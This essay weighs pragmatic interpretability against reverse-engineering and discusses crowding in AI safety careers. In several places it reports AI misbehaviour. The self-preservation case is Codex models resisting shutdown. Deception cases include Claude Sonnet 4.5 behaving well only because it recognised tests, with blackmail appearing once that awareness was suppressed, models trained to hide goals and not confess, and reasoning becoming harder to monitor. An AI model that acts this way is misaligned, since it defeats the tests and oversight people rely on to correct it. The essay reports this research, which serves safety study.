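Curiosity-driven projects can start without a proxy task. The team suggests exploring for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a prediction that tests the findings. The prediction should be about the model's behaviour. If a steering vector built from test-related prompts makes a model blackmail people more often, that is better evidence than a sparse autoencoder direction that looks like test awareness.

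### The sparse autoencoder evidence

The team arrived at this method after a frustrating year. In early 2024 they worked on the two quantities in the training formula for sparse autoencoders, trying to reduce the approximation error while keeping few parts active. They found better designs but didn't know how useful the improvement was. Zero error would have been wonderful, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a slight reduction would let people do. Nanda said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that he hadn't learned much in those six months.

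They learned more from practical tasks. They had predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable parts would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. Results were also poor for unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). Sparse autoencoders did seem to help in other researchers' work on detecting personal information, though other methods did better on English-only data.

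Sparse autoencoders were more useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. Two MATS participants, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, were using them to study why models make things up and came across directions that seemed to track whether the model recognized a person or thing. Steering with these directions made the model invent facts about things it didn't recognize, or say it didn't know about things it did recognize. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were worth using for discovery but did not justify the effort the field had put into them.

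### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a steering vector for test awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations during the tests, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this method, although DeepMind's team would have expected them to be good at isolating such an abstract concept.

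The 8% figure is an imperfect measure of how the model would behave outside tests, because the steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. The vector might also contain something related to misconduct, in which case subtracting it could cause bad behaviour. DeepMind's team doubts that this happened but thinks it is important to check. Lindsey's team also found vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. The result therefore depends on which vector a researcher picks, and searching for the one that produces the most misbehaviour would create the result the researcher meant to measure.

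Even so, the 0% score was clearly misleading, and a method that needs few resources exposed the problem. It probably belongs in Casper's fourth tier, since DeepMind's team couldn't think of an alternative they expected to work better.

### Looking for hidden goals

Sparse autoencoders did better in a blind auditing game. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes how one group trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and gave it to four other teams to investigate. Three teams found the goal. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of new research, lists sparse autoencoders among the most effective methods, along with analysing the training data and writing the start of the model's reply for it.

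DeepMind's team admired the study but had a reservation: the researchers were given the training data, and a small fraction of the documents in it were obviously suspicious. Some of the winning solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents. The training data of a model with a real hidden goal might not contain any like them.

A larger test has since given weaker support to interpretability tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, using four training methods for each of 14 hidden behaviours, and taught them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit up to ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this to over 50% without using the models' activations. They had another model write a wide variety of prompts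 and collected the replies.

Sparse autoencoders generally gave the agent limited help. But some models had been taught to push back subtly against AI regulation, and in one version the agent never discovered this through conversation. When it was given the sparse autoencoder's most active directions on 50 generic prompts, it saw clusters about AI governance and regulatory frameworks, guessed the behaviour and confirmed it with further questions. An average across all 56 models doesn't show this kind of result. A tool that usually adds little may still be worth running if it finds something that all the methods that take less effort miss.

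### Can a proxy mislead?

A proxy task can stop tracking the goal behind it. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that only works when a model writes that it is about to lie. It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep testing their methods on different data and to replace the proxy if it no longer tracks the goal.

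The same problem affects model organisms. Training a model narrowly to have a flaw can leave traces in its activations that make the flaw easier to find, even on unrelated text. A model that developed a hidden goal during ordinary training might not have these traces. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools reliably produced evidence of the hidden behaviour but didn't help the agent find it, because the agent used them too little, followed false leads or failed to draw the right conclusion. Testing only whether the tools produced evidence would have made them look more useful than they were.

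Yogesh raises a different objection in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, which is that researchers can improve a number without understanding the model, and improving the number tends to take priority. Interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals but compete with people who just try prompts, so the projects that survive are those that beat prompting, whether or not they explain anything. Yogesh's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, released in May 2026, which use a language model to describe another model's activations in words. Agents using them beat the alternatives at auditing a deliberately misaligned model, even without its training data. But Anthropic acknowledges that the descriptions can include things that aren't in the activations, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced them.

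DeepMind's team partly answers this by arguing that a proxy task can test understanding directly. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, two more MATS participants, compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two models differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders its work. The researchers suspected that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do it at the right times. So they had the base model write, and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance because their explanation was at least partly right.

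Not every insight can be turned into a task so early. Lindsey told DeepMind's team that he finds objective tasks useful for final validation but not very helpful before then. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and the researchers spent a month or two without a clear aim before finding a direction that seemed to represent it. They might have found nothing if they had started with a proxy task. DeepMind's team accepts this but notes that Lindsey's group has excellent research taste and early access to new frontier models, where there is a lot to find. Most outsiders have neither, so they have more reason to set a deadline.

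Beginners can meet this standard with small problems. A commenter on *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* argued that solving even a toy problem is valuable evidence if no other method can solve it. The evidence comes from the comparison with other methods, which a student can make on a small model.

### Where Casper and DeepMind agree

DeepMind's team names Casper among the people who made these points earlier. Both think researchers should show that interpretability helps with tasks, compare it fairly with simpler methods, and continue exploratory work as a smaller share of the total. Academic opinion is moving the same way. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, proposes judging interpretability by whether it leads to concrete decisions outside the field.

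Casper and DeepMind's team differ over what the tasks are for. Casper wanted shared benchmarks that would show which tools are competitive for engineers. DeepMind's team treats a proxy task as temporary and warns against optimising for it blindly. The team can be satisfied with an explanation that correctly predicts the effect of changing the prompt, whereas Casper's 2024 ranking puts a successful prediction only in the second of five tiers. Casper also hoped in 2023 that automation might eventually translate networks into readable programs, while DeepMind's team now sees near-complete reverse-engineering as only one of several bets.

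## Deciding between interpretability and less crowded work

A researcher who has found a useful problem in interpretability might still do more good in another part of AI safety, because so many people already work on interpretability. Arguments about crowding often mix two claims. One is that interpretability has too many researchers compared with the rest of AI safety, which would be a reason to leave. The other is that too many interpretability researchers pursue ambitious reverse-engineering, which would be a reason to stay and change topic. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the other. A headcount alone can't establish either, since a large field may still need more people if its problems matter enough.

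### The headcounts

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 67 active organisations doing technical safety research, with the equivalent of 604 full-time staff. About a fifth of these staff, 122, are in groups it labels as interpretability. Another 100 are in groups that evaluate models for dangerous behaviour, 21 are in AI security groups, and 11 are in groups working on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were working against its developers.

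These figures are shaky because each organisation gets a single label. All 40 safety researchers listed for Anthropic count as interpretability, while all 30 at Google DeepMind, including Nanda's team, count as miscellaneous. Interpretability's share would fall to 14% if none of Anthropic's 40 worked on it, and rise to 25% if all 30 at DeepMind did. The headcounts for each group are also guesses, based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. A commenter noticed that updates kept raising the figures for past years, and asked whether the true total might be 50 to 100% higher.

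*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts people by research topic and gives higher numbers. It estimates that 100 to 200 people work on reverse engineering alone, and another 50 to 100 on sparse autoencoders and similar tools. By comparison, it estimates that 10 to 50 people work on filtering dangerous material out of training data, and 5 to 20 on defending models against poisoned data. By its own account, the review was written by people who aren't specialists in most of these topics and who spent only about two hours on each entry. Still, in both sources, interpretability is one of the largest areas of technical safety research.

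Conference papers show a different trend. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Interpretability's share of the safety papers fell from 55.9% to 32.5%, while work on attacking, defending and restricting models rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 share comes from fewer than 50 safety papers, so it is unreliable. The percentages imply that interpretability still grew from about 20 papers in 2020 to more than 400 in 2025, but the rest of safety research grew faster. The count covers all interpretability work that offers general insight into models, mechanistic or not, and excludes workshop papers.

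There is much less evidence that ambitious reverse-engineering is too large a part of interpretability. The review's estimate for pragmatic interpretability, 30 to 60 people, is about a third of its estimate for reverse engineering, but it doesn't seem to be a separate count. The catch-all entry for "other interpretability" has the same estimate and the same ten names in the same order. The review also has separate entries for monitoring concepts and for changing activations, which cover the probes and steering vectors that Nanda's team recommends. Adding those to the pragmatic entry gives 100 to 260 people, at least as many as reverse engineering. The reverse-engineering entry also includes work on AI agents that audit models, which isn't really an attempt to explain a whole network.

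Nanda's team considered this question at the end of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and found the answer "pretty hard to tell". They had the impression that most people in the field favoured curiosity-driven basic science. They found it harder to say how much ambitious reverse-engineering, a narrower category, people did in practice.

The balance has probably shifted since then. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to understand models fully, but over the past year has moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of the best-known company teams have now made this move, so a newcomer who avoids reverse-engineering because of 2025 headcounts may be relying on outdated numbers.

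### The case for leaving, and the replies

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made an early case against the field in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023). He argued that too many junior safety researchers were doing interpretability instead of other technical work, and that the usual explanations of how it would reduce risk were weak. He thought using interpretability to catch a deceptive model was out of reach, and that interpretability could do harm by giving people a false sense of control. He preferred to prevent deception, for example by building systems whose reasoning stays readable.

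Nanda accepts part of this and no longer expects interpretability to guarantee against deception. But he told 80,000 Hours that companies need a portfolio of imperfect checks, and that interpretability can help them test a model, monitor it cheaply and investigate it after something goes wrong. A method can be useful in such a portfolio even if relying on it alone would be dangerous.

Segerie's alternative has also become harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes methods that read activations more valuable, but it is also a reason for more people to work on keeping reasoning readable. The 2025 field count lists only one organisation, with four people, under monitoring written reasoning, although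 company teams work on it too.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the field should shrink. They compare a neural network to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. They doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of a leading model, whose parameters fill terabytes, into an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. Any short explanation would leave out the rare cases, where they think the danger often lies.

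Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has had plenty of time to prove itself. For example, in 2023 a DeepMind team spent months studying Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of components involved in one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those components did worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns so far "roughly nonexistent" and recommend planning as if mechanistic interpretability won't succeed.

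Hendrycks and Hiscott instead propose representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to detect or change what a model does. They report that it has made models more honest and removed dangerous knowledge from them. But probes and steering vectors do much the same thing, and Nanda's team recommends both. So Hendrycks and Hiscott make a good case against ambitious reverse-engineering, but a much weaker one against working with activations. A newcomer who agrees with them could stay in interpretability and use different methods.

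Later evidence also counts against their verdict on returns. Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year supports their preference for simple methods, but it was still a useful result from an interpretability team.

Hendrycks went further in a comment on the DeepMind post. He said he had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, his 2021 list of research problems, but had included systemic safety, which roughly means using AI to strengthen society's defences. He blamed interpretability's long dominance partly on a culture of genius worship. Many readers disagreed with the comment. Another commenter thought that if powerful AI might arrive soon, interpretability researchers should consider activism and policy to gain more time. The 2025 field count lists about 80 people at organisations labelled as advocacy, fewer than in interpretability.

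Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the opposite appeal in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful models would arrive first. He asked academics and independent researchers in particular to work on interpretability, because much of the work doesn't need huge computing power. Hendrycks and Hiscott replied that an MRI scan shows which areas of the brain are active but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron, so the comparison favours their own approach.

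Amodei's essay gives reasons to think the problem is important. Nanda also thinks it is important, but he considers the field oversubscribed, because the puzzles are attractive, the teaching materials are good and a first project costs almost nothing, all of which would draw people in whether or not the field needed them. He still wants the field to remain well funded, and told 80,000 Hours that his change of mind was no reason to massively scale it down. He also did more than almost anyone to create the teaching materials, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate the crowding.

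### What one more person adds

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how much crowding could matter. Suppose the value of a field's work grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it:

$$V(N) = k \ln N$$

$N$ is the number of people, and $k$ reflects how much the field's problems matter and how easy it is to make progress on them. Under this assumption, growing from 100 people to 200 adds only as much value as growing from 10 to 20. One more person adds approximately

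$$\frac{dV}{dN} = \frac{k}{N}$$

If a field of 200 people and a field of 40 have the same $k$, a newcomer adds $k/200$ to the larger field and $k/40$ to the smaller one, which is five times as much. They would have to be five times as productive in the larger field to justify choosing it.

Crowding could be a strong reason to move from interpretability to AI control, but it is hardly a reason to move to evaluations. The 2025 field count found 122 people in interpretability, 100 in evaluations and 11 in AI control. To make up for the crowding, a newcomer would need to be about 11 times as productive in interpretability as in AI control, but only 1.2 times as productive as in evaluations.

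The least realistic assumption is that $k$ is the same everywhere. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who commented on the DeepMind post, thinks mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations (the theory of what an intelligent agent is) are about the only parts of AI safety that seem robustly good. He isn't sure that evaluations or most governance work help at all. For anyone who shares this view, it matters little how few people work on evaluations or governance. Rohin Shah, whom Nanda's team thanks for shaping its views, replied that ordinary engineering work on safety reduces risk substantially on average. Better headcounts won't bring people who disagree this much about $k$ to agree about crowding.

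Productivity also varies a lot between people, which is why Nanda puts so much weight on personal fit. A person who finds control research dull may give it up within a year, even if they would be five times as productive there. The DeepMind team also says that people often get much more done when they find the work exciting. Newcomers are bad at predicting what will excite them, so they would probably learn more from spending a week or two on a small project in each field than from counting again how many people work in it.

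Skills matter most for people who have already trained in interpretability. DeepMind's team thinks the habit of forming and testing hypotheses about a model carries over well to auditing, attacking other people's safety methods and checking suspected misbehaviour, but less well to political advocacy or protecting a company's servers. Suppose someone plans to work for three years and would spend the first year retraining for the smaller field. They would have only two years to work in it, so to justify staying in the larger field they would need to be about 3.3 times as productive there, instead of the five times needed if they could switch without retraining.

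The model also assumes that a newcomer can get started in either field. Most people need a mentor, and a field of 11 people can't supervise many beginners. In interpretability, Nanda alone has worked with about 60 participants, according to MATS. But a person who wins one of the roughly eight places in the main phase of Nanda's programme takes it from somebody nearly as good. Their contribution to the field is then only the difference between the two, which may be much less than $k/N$. Someone who could get by without a mentor, or who could learn to supervise others, is probably more valuable in either field than the formula suggests.

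### Where outsiders have an advantage

Nanda's team believes its advice applies broadly outside AI companies. The team has access to frontier models, their training data and a lot of computing power, and prefers projects that use them. It adds that simple methods may suit outsiders even better because those methods need less equipment. If company teams choose the projects that only they can do, outsiders should look for good projects that don't need that access.

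One such project is to check published claims, and neither of the following examples needs a frontier model. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study of BERT, a language model from Google. The researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a particular neuron and saw a clear pattern. When they repeated this with a different collection of text, the neuron responded most to other kinds of sentence. In another study, researchers replaced layers of an image model with random numbers and found that some saliency maps barely changed, so those maps couldn't have been showing what the model had learned.

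Sparse autoencoders have had similar scrutiny. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a nonprofit, found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts learn different features. The shallow review lists this result among the main critiques of the method. When a company reports what its sparse autoencoder found, anyone can ask whether a second one, trained on an open model from a different random start, would find it too.

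Company researchers also lack access to their competitors' models. When Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown despite a clear instruction, DeepMind's team could only speculate about the cause because the models were closed. An outsider studying those models is no worse off than a Google employee. Outsiders may also find it easier to publish results that embarrass a company. Nanda's team felt it had to address the suspicion that it had changed direction to prove its usefulness to Google, and said it had a lot of freedom to choose its work. An outsider doesn't face that suspicion, though someone who hopes to be hired by Anthropic or depends on a funder who favors a particular method faces other pressures.

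Independent researchers could also work on open-weight models, which outsiders can retrain as well as look inside. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on such models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). One question on the lab's list is whether training can improve a model's ability to defend computer systems more than its ability to attack them. This is close to what Hendrycks means by systemic safety, and someone used to experimenting on models could apply those skills to it. It is hard to know how crowded this area is. The shallow review estimates that between 10 and 100 people work on reducing harm from open-weight models, and in the illustration the value of one more person would differ tenfold between those two figures.

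### Long-term bets

Ngo objected mainly that the DeepMind post asked researchers to explain in advance how their work would help. He thinks this is nearly impossible for the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. He worries that researchers who consider only plans likely to succeed within ten years will stop looking for deep truths about intelligence. Two longer replies to the post, David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* and Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also defended this kind of research.

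Shah answered that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from gradual improvements. A commenter who agreed thought that searching for a massive shift in understanding might reduce risk even more, or might just waste a great deal of time. Another pointed out that open-ended curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about, so it doesn't guarantee good results.

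DeepMind's team concedes more to Ngo than its main advice suggests. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but all of them want some. They expect the field to do too much of it, because it is what many researchers enjoy most. They also accept that someone who expects powerful AI to work very differently from today's language models has more reason to study the foundations. For that person, they suggest topics that have stayed relevant for years and across different designs, such as superposition.

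That was in December 2025, when Anthropic's team was still the most prominent supporter of full understanding. The team now looks 6 to 18 months ahead, so people outside the leading companies will probably have to do more of the long-term work if it is to get done. Some researchers are still optimistic. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, argued in a 26,000-word blog post that neural networks may be easier to read than most people think. According to Newsroom America, which summarised a report in *MIT Technology Review*, other researchers responded with both praise and scepticism.

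In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend pragmatic interpretability to people who want to make models safer soon, and ambitious interpretability to those whose main goal is to eventually guarantee that a model has no harmful behaviour. They note that the ambitious results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings and may not carry over to frontier models. They treat how to divide people and money between the two as an open question that technical work can't settle.

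Not every outsider can make such a bet. A 12-week programme is too short for one, and a person living on a six-month grant needs something to show before it runs out. Doctoral students and academics have the most freedom, but even they need the right materials. Barez and colleagues point out that research on how models develop during training depends on copies of the model saved along the way, which are hard to obtain. A student who wants to spend years on this should find out which open models come with those copies before choosing a question.
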